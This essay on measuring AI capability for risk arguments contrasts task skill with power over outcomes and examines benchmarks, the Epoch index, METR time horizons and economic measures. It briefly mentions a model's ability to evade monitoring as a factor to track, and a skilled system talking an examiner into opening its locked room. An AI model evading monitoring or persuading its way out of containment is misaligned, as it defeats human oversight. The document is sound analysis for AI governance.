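# Measuring AI capability for risk arguments: task skill or power over outcomes

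## What a risk argument needs from a measure of capability

An AI system's capability is what it can do. Developers measure it to show progress, and governments measure it to decide which systems need watching. A capability measure is a rule that assigns each system a level of capability, which shows which systems are more capable and perhaps by how much. Some measures count correct answers on a test. Others use the money a system's work brings in, the machines it can control or the rivals it can beat. Different measures often rank systems in the same order, but not always, and the differences matter most when someone argues that AI will become dangerous once it is capable enough.

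"Capability" entered that debate partly as a replacement for "intelligence", a word that leads people into arguments about consciousness and real understanding. *When discussing AI risks talk about capabilities*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, recommends the change. It reduces the case for worry to the claims that the world is on track to build generally capable AI within a few decades and that such AI would probably outcompete or overpower humans. Changing the word clears up some confusion but doesn't settle what "capability" means.

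### The argument in three lines

Slightly expanded, the bare argument runs like this:

1. The forecast: AI systems will reach capability level L.
2. The danger claim: a system at level L could cause a catastrophe.
3. The conduct claim: some such system will do so, through its own aims or those of its users.

L stands for whatever level the arguer has in mind. AI companies set such levels when they write safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, developers use these frameworks to name worrying capabilities in advance and to tie test results to decisions about building or releasing a model. A level of this kind is a danger threshold, the point on a capability measure at which serious harm becomes possible according to a developer, a law or an argument.

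The conduct claim is about goals and misuse, which need separate evidence. The word "capability" appears in both the forecast and the danger claim, and the argument is valid only if it means the same thing in each. If Anna will soon be a strong chess player, and strong people can lift pianos, it doesn't follow that Anna will soon be able to lift a piano, because "strong" has a different meaning in each premise.

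A shift in meaning is harder to spot when the word is "capable". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) begins the argument with AI systems "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk", meaning a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's potential. A table in the review describes this capability as the ability to perform many important tasks at or above human level. The first wording makes it true by definition that such systems are dangerous, so the argument depends entirely on the forecast that they will be built. Under the table's wording, test results could confirm the forecast, but the claim that such systems are dangerous would need a defence. Hadshar adds other preconditions, such as the consistent pursuit of goals and a system's awareness that it is an AI, but none of them concerns what the system has access to.

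Task skill is how well a system performs the defined tasks it is given. Power over outcomes is how far a system can determine what happens in the world, given what it can reach and use. Anyone who measures task skill for the forecast but assumes power over outcomes in the danger claim needs the skill-to-power premise, which is that a system with enough task skill will have, or will gain, enough power to cause a catastrophe. That premise may well be true, and some writers build part of it into their definitions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), for example, counts only skill at tasks that bring significant power.

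Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual form of the risk argument shifts between two senses of "intelligence". The claim that superintelligent AI is coming and would escape human control relies on general intelligence, a full set of cognitive abilities at or above the human level. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason about how to achieve whatever goal one has. They argued that a machine with the full set of abilities could also reason about ethics, and might drop a murderous goal. Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can think about ethics as well as anyone, but it will judge a change of goal by how many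 paperclips the change would produce.

The reply deals well with goals, but it makes the forecast harder to support. One of the definitions of instrumental intelligence that Häggström takes from Müller and Cannon is Stuart Russell's: an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants. Achieving what it wants depends on tools and opportunities as well as reasoning. The forecast therefore has to be that AI systems will achieve what they want in the world, and a high exam score is weaker evidence of that than of clever reasoning.

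### Four families of measure

Most capability measures belong to one of four families. The most familiar is task performance, which a driving examiner measures by setting a fixed list of manoeuvres and counting the faults. Economic output is what someone will pay for the work. A restaurant's takings measure this, and a mediocre cook beside a railway station may earn more than a brilliant one on an empty street. Control over physical technology is the ability to direct machines, energy and materials. A crane driver can lift twenty tonnes of steel, while a highly qualified engineer without access to the crane can't. Strategic advantage is capability relative to rivals. Someone who runs 100 metres in eleven seconds would win a school sports day but come last in an Olympic final.

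An agent's position is the resources, permissions, trust and connections it can draw on, as distinct from its skill. The cook's street and the crane driver's key are examples. Humans depend on position more than they tend to notice. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Even measures within one family can disagree about which model is more capable. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. A capability index is a single number fitted to a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, compared the two measures on models from its competitor OpenAI. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026),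 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's in-house index, against 149 for o3. The mismatch fairly clearly arises because developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares o3 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with roughly the same loss and an index score of 127, and attributes much of o3's higher score to that later stage.

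### The sealed system and the wired system

Measures of task skill and measures of power over outcomes can disagree completely. Consider a hypothetical machine, the sealed system, in a locked room with no network connection, phone line or robot arm. Examiners bring it problems from mathematics, medicine, law and military planning, mark its answers on the spot, record the score and burn the paper. The machine gets nearly everything right, including problems that have defeated the best human specialists.

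The wired system does about as well as a tired trainee on the same exams. But to save money, banks have given it the passwords to move funds, manufacturers let it run their production lines, and several armies let it send orders to units in the field. Nobody reviews what it does, so one misread decimal point could stop wage payments across a whole country.

Which system is more capable depends on the measure. The sealed system is far ahead on task skill. It scores zero on economic output because nobody uses its answers, while a large share of several countries' payments and manufacturing passes through the wired system, though it is debatable how much of that value to credit to the software rather than to the banks and factories. The wired system also leads on control over physical technology. Strategic advantage is harder to rank. Today only the wired system could hurt an opponent, but with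 equal access the sealed system would probably outmanoeuvre it quite soon. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts the power a system has now or the power it could gain.

If L in the three-line argument is a level of task skill, the sealed system fulfils the forecast but is a counterexample to the danger claim. If L is instead a level of power over outcomes, the wired system reached it some time ago, and no exam would have shown that.

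Someone who worries about skill could reply that nobody spends billions on a machine in order to burn its answers. Developers want useful systems, and useful systems need readers, tools and accounts. A skilled enough system might also talk an examiner into opening the door. Both points are sensible and support the skill-to-power premise, but neither applies to the wired system, which became dangerous without much skill.

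Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject the simple inference from more capable AI to greater danger, largely for this reason. They argue that severity depends on capability together with autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and the state of the safeguards, and that quite limited systems can be hard to control once people connect them to consequential decisions. They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what institutions can control, but concede that neither has an agreed measure, so the size of the gap cannot yet be calculated.

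### Scales, headroom and ceilings

Even when people agree on what to measure, the numbers can be more or less informative. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since second place might be a metre behind first or a mile. On an interval scale, equal steps stand for equal differences. In Celsius, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is the point at which water freezes. A ratio scale has a true zero, so twice the number means twice the quantity. Kelvin, which starts from absolute zero, is a ratio scale for temperature.

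Exam marks form a ratio scale as counts of marks, but not as measures of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that a pupil with 6 out of 10 is not 50% better at maths than a pupil with 4. The marks record answers to ten particular questions, which are only loosely linked to ability at maths, and may be even more loosely linked to whatever an employer or a regulator cares about. The pupil with the higher mark is still probably better, but the marks show how much better only if the links are extremely tight. An autopilot may be almost useless until its reliability is within a fraction of a percent of perfect, while for scientific breakthroughs any success rate above zero could be transformative. The same ten-point gain on a test might therefore add almost no value or almost all of it, depending on the task. *Position: AI Evaluations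 Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues more generally that a score is an inference, and that anyone who reads it as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what being capable means.

The forecast and the danger claim require only a ranking of systems by capability, with a threshold L marked on it. Stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the same systems on each side of L. Claims about timing require more. An analyst who extends a straight line through past scores to find when it crosses L assumes that progress is steady in those units. Other units could rank the systems identically but bend the line and change the date. Calling one system "ten times as capable" as another also requires a scale with a true zero.

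Headroom is the room left on a measure, or in a task, above a stated level such as that of the best humans. If the best human scores 90 on a test marked out of 100, the test has ten points of headroom above that level. A ceiling is the point at which no headroom is left, and it can have different causes.

The ceiling of a test is a limit of the measuring instrument. An alcohol thermometer can't measure the temperature of cooking oil above alcohol's boiling point, even though the oil can get hotter. The ceiling of a task is the best result anyone could achieve at it. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a bright child can learn to play perfectly, so even a superior intelligence could only draw against that child. The ceiling of the world comes from physics, chance and the time that things take. A radio signal needs at least three minutes to reach Mars, however clever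 the sender, and no forecaster can predict a fair roulette wheel better than chance.

Confusing these ceilings leads to two opposite errors. One is to mistake scores that flatten out near 100% for a stall in AI progress when the test has no harder questions. The other is to assume that because a test could always be harder, the task or the world must leave room for unlimited improvement.

The ceiling of the test is the urgent problem for anyone trying to show that a system is still below L, because a perfect score puts a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how METR's own tasks ran into this problem. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually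 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but a dozen or so of the tasks. The best estimate of its time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence range was 60 hours because there were so few tasks it couldn't do. The post forecasts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same pace, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

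### Tests for a good measure

A measure of capability in a risk argument should distinguish between highly capable systems. It should also be observable before the harm occurs, track whatever makes a system dangerous, and be hard to game.

Measures that are more relevant to a risk tend to give less early warning. Losing a war, for example, is highly relevant evidence about strategic advantage, but it comes too late to serve as a warning. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a milder version of this point about figures on AI use and economic impact, which generally mean more than benchmark scores but arrive later and are harder to collect. To judge relevance, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes asking how much closer a capability moves a particular actor to a specified harm. A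 model can write large amounts of propaganda, but political influence also takes an audience and a platform. Similarly, expert laboratory advice doesn't supply the biological materials. This question is useful because it takes the actor's position into account, but answering it takes far more work than giving a model a multiple-choice exam.

Pretraining loss is a good test case because a serious proposal now relies on it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form. He wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

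Loss works well as an early warning because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training, and well before release. It has also kept distinguishing new models from old ones while, as Lorica notes, many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss cannot fall below some minimum, since no model can predict text perfectly, but no one knows what that minimum is.

Loss does much worse on relevance. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 has the higher index score. Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to power over outcomes than the ability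 to predict text is.

The remaining worry is that companies will game the measure. A company with a product to sell wants its model to look capable, but under a limit it would rather the model looked weak. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the deliberately silly example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity, the worst possible score, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but they might miss an unusual choice of training data that worsens the score just as effectively, and it may be unclear whether such a choice counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a competent third party does the judging.

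## Task skill: benchmark scores, capability indexes and time horizons

Task skill is the easiest kind of capability to measure, so tests of it supply most of the evidence for the forecast in the risk argument. A developer can test a model soon after training it, without waiting to see how much money it earns or whom it outcompetes. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers the model gets right. Capability indexes and time horizons are built from such results.

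### How a benchmark gives a score

To score a model on a benchmark, testers give it every task, mark each attempt right or wrong, and report the percentage right. The useful range is often narrower than 0 to 100, because random guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions and a flawless model would lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong.

Testers learn most when models get around half the questions right. On a hundred-question benchmark, models that score 40% and 60% differ by twenty questions, while models that score 98% and 99% differ by only one, which may be badly worded. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best models score too close to the top to be told apart.

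Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, shows how fast scores can approach a test's maximum. Long Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, when the best score was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools during the exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have also issued a refined version of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 already gets 68% of those right.

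Some measures are designed to reach their maximum at human level. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, each worth 10%. A system that only just equals such an adult in every area gets 100%, and so would one that far surpassed every human. The scale works well for judging whether AI has reached human level, but it is much less useful in a risk argument if the dangerous level L is somewhere above that point, or if a system can be dangerous well below it. For example, a system that was brilliant at hacking but had no long-term memory would lose ten points and might still be a serious threat to a bank.

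Even when models score well below the maximum on a test, a higher score may not show what has improved. FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, has 300 problems in its main set, so a 20-point rise means 60 more solutions. The score would rise by the same amount whether the model had become better at mathematics in general or had learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. Some models also solve more of the hardest problems than their rivals but fewer of the easier ones, so it is unclear which model is better at maths.

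### Joining many benchmarks into one index

When a harder test replaces a saturated one, scores on the two can't be compared directly, because 60% on the harder test shows more skill than 60% on the easier one. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit papers of different difficulty. If enough pupils have sat both papers, the school can work out how much harder one is and put everyone on a single scale.

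The Epoch Capabilities Index does this for AI. The research group Epoch AI publishes it, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that one equation gives the score of any model on any benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, x is zero and the model scores 50%.

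Ho and colleagues suppose that scores rise in proportion to capability, except where a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for the model. Scores are flat at those two extremes, and smoothing the corners where the slope meets the flat parts gives an S-shape. Real scores also tend to follow a rough S-curve over time and as developers use more computing power.

To get capability from a score s, one runs the equation backwards:

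C − D = (1/α) × ln(s/(1 − s))

The fraction s/(1 − s) is the odds of a right answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% has odds of about 0.37, whose logarithm is −1, so the model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 88% has odds of about 7.3, whose logarithm is 2, so it is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and three units above the first model.

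The equation also shows why saturated tests are uninformative. On the same benchmark, an improvement of a tenth of a unit adds about 2.5 points to a score of 50%, half a point to a score of 95%, and a tenth of a point to a score of 99%. An index avoids this problem as long as at least one of its benchmarks is still hard for the best models.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This procedure doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does halving them all while doubling the slopes. They therefore gave WinoGrande, an easy test of language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability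 of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's public index uses a different scale that puts GPT-5 at about 150, so a model's number is meaningful only in comparison with others on the same scale.

For more recent models, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164 on a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, so the top model depends on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues found a similar split among older models. Anthropic's models did better than expected from their index scores on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's showed the opposite pattern.

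A single number still captures a good deal. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average. The ranking also mostly agrees with what people find when they use the models. But leading the index doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Epoch gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the two at the top of its index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

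The distances between models are less well supported than their order, because they depend on the assumed curve. With the logistic curve, raising a score from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit, and so is raising it from 88% to 95%. With a straight line, the second gain would be less than a third as large as the first. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at both ends, it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve.

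IQ test designers also choose the spacing between scores. They rank people by their marks and then fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100, which makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145.

### Time horizons: skill in hours of human work

An index value of 166 means little to anyone who doesn't already know the models. METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at a 50% success rate.

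METR first hires skilled professionals to attempt each task and times those who succeed. It then takes the geometric mean of their times, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. A model then attempts each task, usually six times.

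Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time for the task, t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the standard version like this, with the letters changed here to avoid a clash with the index:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The numbers a and b describe the model. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. The horizon h is therefore 2^(a/b), and the equation becomes:

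p = σ(b(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This has the same form as Epoch's equation, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. The big practical difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch has to infer it from the models' scores.

Suppose b is 0.69, which means that each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of success on two-hour tasks. Its odds are two to one (67%) on one-hour tasks and four to one (80%) on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes. It succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks.

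METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it publishes the figures, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. People often misread it as the time a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the code, so "two hours" means two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

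GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance on every task of about that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for risk because a model may be completely reliable at a dangerous task much longer than its horizon.

METR has found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differ widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Models also do worse on messy work, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

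### How METR ran out of tasks

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes. They found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. At that pace, METR would soon need much longer tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR described the larger suite as already nearly saturated.

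In March METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The news site The Decoder reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so chance results on a few tasks could change the estimate substantially. METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

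With so few hard tasks left, small statistical choices also matter more. In March, METR (2026) described an error in its regularisation, a penalty that stops fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting the error cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. The work also takes months, and models keep improving in the meantime.

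METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

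METR's update also included tests of judgement, on which models did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the contrast to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. A horizon of a week on checkable tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model could run a week-long project in which nobody knows at the start what success would look like. This limitation offers less protection against threats such as breaking into computers, where success is easy to check, than against threats that depend on choosing a good research direction.

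### Errors in the human times

The confidence intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the models, but the human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR couldn't get valid times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure for those. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) worked out how much errors in the human times matter.

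METR averages the times of only the people who finished a task, and counting those who tried and failed raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR suspects that its times are too long, because its testers knew less about the tasks than a professional doing the same job would.

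The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is multiplied by 2.3 and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look too slow.

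Even a large error in the level has a limited effect on a forecast. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it moves the date at which horizons reach any given length by a little over four months. Whether the trend will continue matters more for predicting when models will manage month-long software tasks. The same error is more serious for an auditor who has to certify that today's model is below a fixed horizon, because it could easily change the result.

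### Groups of people as a yardstick

Time horizons compare a model with one person at a time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a way to extend the comparison to groups. Ngo calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at quick questions, and a one-year AGI at almost any project. Ngo then adds a second variable, n, and requires the system to outperform n experts working together for time t. He thinks of superintelligence as roughly a system that could outdo all eight billion humans working together for a year.

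This leaves the measure plenty of room to rise, since one can always specify a larger group or a longer period. But the test would be hard to run at that scale. One set of human baselines for 50 one-year projects, with a team of ten experts on each, would take 500 years of labour. Nobody can use the whole human race as a control group, and judges might struggle to mark work that no smaller group could have produced.

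With two numbers, the measure also no longer gives a simple ranking of systems. One system might beat a hundred people working for an hour but lose to one person working for a year, while another does the reverse. The comparison also leaves room for higher scores only on tasks where more people or more time would help, which excludes noughts and crosses.

Ngo's scheme still helps to specify what a forecast means. "A system that outperforms a hundred security experts working for a month" is a much clearer description of L than "superhuman hacking", even if the evidence for it has to come from smaller tests.

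### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line, while a graph of time horizons in hours curves steeply upwards. Lewis argues that these are pictures of the same thing with different vertical axes. The evidence from Epoch's own work supports this. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's figures, this formula accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

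horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, the formula gives a time horizon of about three hours, which is fairly close to METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes. Ho and colleagues also found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Under the formula, that steady gain makes the horizon grow exponentially, by a factor of 7.6 a year, or a doubling about every four months.

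Lewis uses two Anthropic models to show how much the size of an improvement depends on the choice of scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to minutes, this gain of 426 minutes is larger than all the progress in computing up to and including Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is about 1.3 doublings. In raw score, it is about eight percentage points, since each doubling corresponds to roughly six points on METR's suite.

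Hardly anyone who used both models would choose the description in minutes. Lewis admits that the example is convenient, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon was very uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the step was only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was larger than all earlier progress on both horizons, so the oddity doesn't depend on the Opus 4.6 result alone.

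The obvious fix is to use the logarithm, and Lewis explains why that might be right. People seem to need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. A maths student might spend an afternoon on a problem that would take an ordinary adult weeks of study, yet few people would call the student a hundred times better at maths. METR's own engineers completed some tasks from their own code about ten times faster than the people METR had hired to measure how long the tasks take. If steadily harder tasks take exponentially longer, steady improvement in a model will look exponential when measured in hours. The curve would then come from how people work as much as from how AI is advancing.

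But equal steps in the logarithm of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models, letting difficulty rise with human time along whatever curve fitted best. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above and below that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than the usual straight line on every measure they tried. No one can tell in advance whether the relationship will flatten or steepen again among the week-long tasks that METR is now adding.

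Lewis's most serious objection is that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark designers choose questions that separate current models from their immediate successors. If new benchmarks respond to smaller and smaller differences in ability, scores can keep rising steadily while real progress slows. Epoch's equation can be used to distinguish this from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, shifted or stretched, and Lewis doubts that assumption.

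Lewis examines an apparent acceleration in 2024, visible in both the index and the time horizons. Around that time, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. In Epoch's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's suite has a similar break between very short software tasks and longer ones. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Lewis calls this far from conclusive, since the pattern also fits a real acceleration that the index measured correctly.

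A model's time horizon can fall when the model performs better, which makes the horizon hard to treat as a direct measurement of capability. Opus 4.6 failed a few of METR's very short tasks. Changing those failures to passes lowers its horizon by about a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% success at a shorter task length.

Lewis argues that more sophisticated statistics won't remove the problem. If testers selected only questions where the chance of a correct answer rises equally sharply with ability, the scale would have real intervals. But those intervals would measure the odds of answering such questions correctly, which may not be proportional to ability in the subject. If testers instead dropped the assumption about the shape of the curve, they could only rank the models. Lewis suggests using specific questions and real-world indicators instead, with economic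 figures as perhaps the least bad summary.

### Replies to the sceptics

Epoch defends its index as more than a ranking. According to Lewis, Epoch maintains that equal steps on the index represent roughly equal gains in capability, or at least in how impressive the models are, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. It also treats changes in the trend as real changes in the speed of progress. The index predicts benchmark scores and time horizons well, so it can't be meaningless.

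Accurate predictions support equal steps less than they seem to, because any stretched version of the index could make the same predictions with a suitably adjusted formula. The index has also failed to match people's impressions at least once. Ho and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas many users had been more impressed by the earlier jump. They suggest that people noticed the later jump less because many other models came out in between, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Either could be true, but people's impressions are a weak check on the index if researchers can explain away the mismatches.

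In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues rate tasks on 18 general scales, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge a task requires, rather than inferring difficulty from which models fail. A language model rates each task using written descriptions of the levels on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. Together, these abilities form a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which the researchers could use to predict its success on tasks it had not yet attempted.

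A task's rating depends on what the task requires, so it stays the same when a new model or benchmark appears. This deals well with the worry that benchmarks change as models do. A profile is also more useful than a total to someone worried about a particular danger, which may need strong planning but very little knowledge of geography. The general scales make difficulty ratings more stable and easier to interpret, but they don't prove that the intervals are equal. Whether the step from level 2 to level 3 equals the step from level 3 to level 4 still depends on the wording of the level descriptions.

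The history of temperature measurement is an encouraging precedent. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, but physicists gradually improved the instruments and the theory until they had a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid. Lewis thinks the measurement of AI could improve in the same way, but with more difficulty. Early thermometers differed only slightly, and physicists could all use the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, whereas AI has few comparable ones.

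The dispute matters most for danger thresholds defined by speed, such as the one in Anthropic's safety framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that AI reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI's contribution.

The meaning of "twice as fast" depends on the scale used to measure capability. If the scale is hours, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months also grows twice as fast every 3.6 months, so progress would count as "twice as fast" within 3.6 months without any change in the trend. On a logarithmic scale, the doubling time would have to halve. The drop from seven months to 3.6 is nearly a halving, but part of it may come from the change in METR's tasks.

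## Economic output as a measure of capability

Measuring capability in money avoids part of the dispute over scales, because twice the revenue is twice as much money. Deciding which dollars to count is harder, because people who discuss AI's economic impact often mean different ones.

### Four things to count

A hypothetical law firm has a model that could draft all its contracts, but its cautious partners let it draft only one in ten. Those drafts would otherwise have taken $50,000 of staff time a year, and the firm pays the developer $2,000. The model scores 100% on contract drafting when measured by the share of paid work it could do. The value of the work it actually does is about $50,000, and the developer's revenue is $2,000. Growth in world output might not change at all if the lawyers spend the time they save on leisure.

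These measures can also move separately. If a rival offers an equally good model for $500, the developer may have to match the price and lose three quarters of its revenue from the firm. If the partners come to trust the model and give it every contract, the value of its work rises tenfold. The model is the same in both cases. The share of work a system could do is the closest of these measures to task skill, because the others also depend on how much people trust the system and what they pay for it.

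### Economic definitions of advanced AI

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the share of work as its measure, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to the number of tasks or to the wages people earn for them, and it's unclear whether physical work such as plumbing counts.

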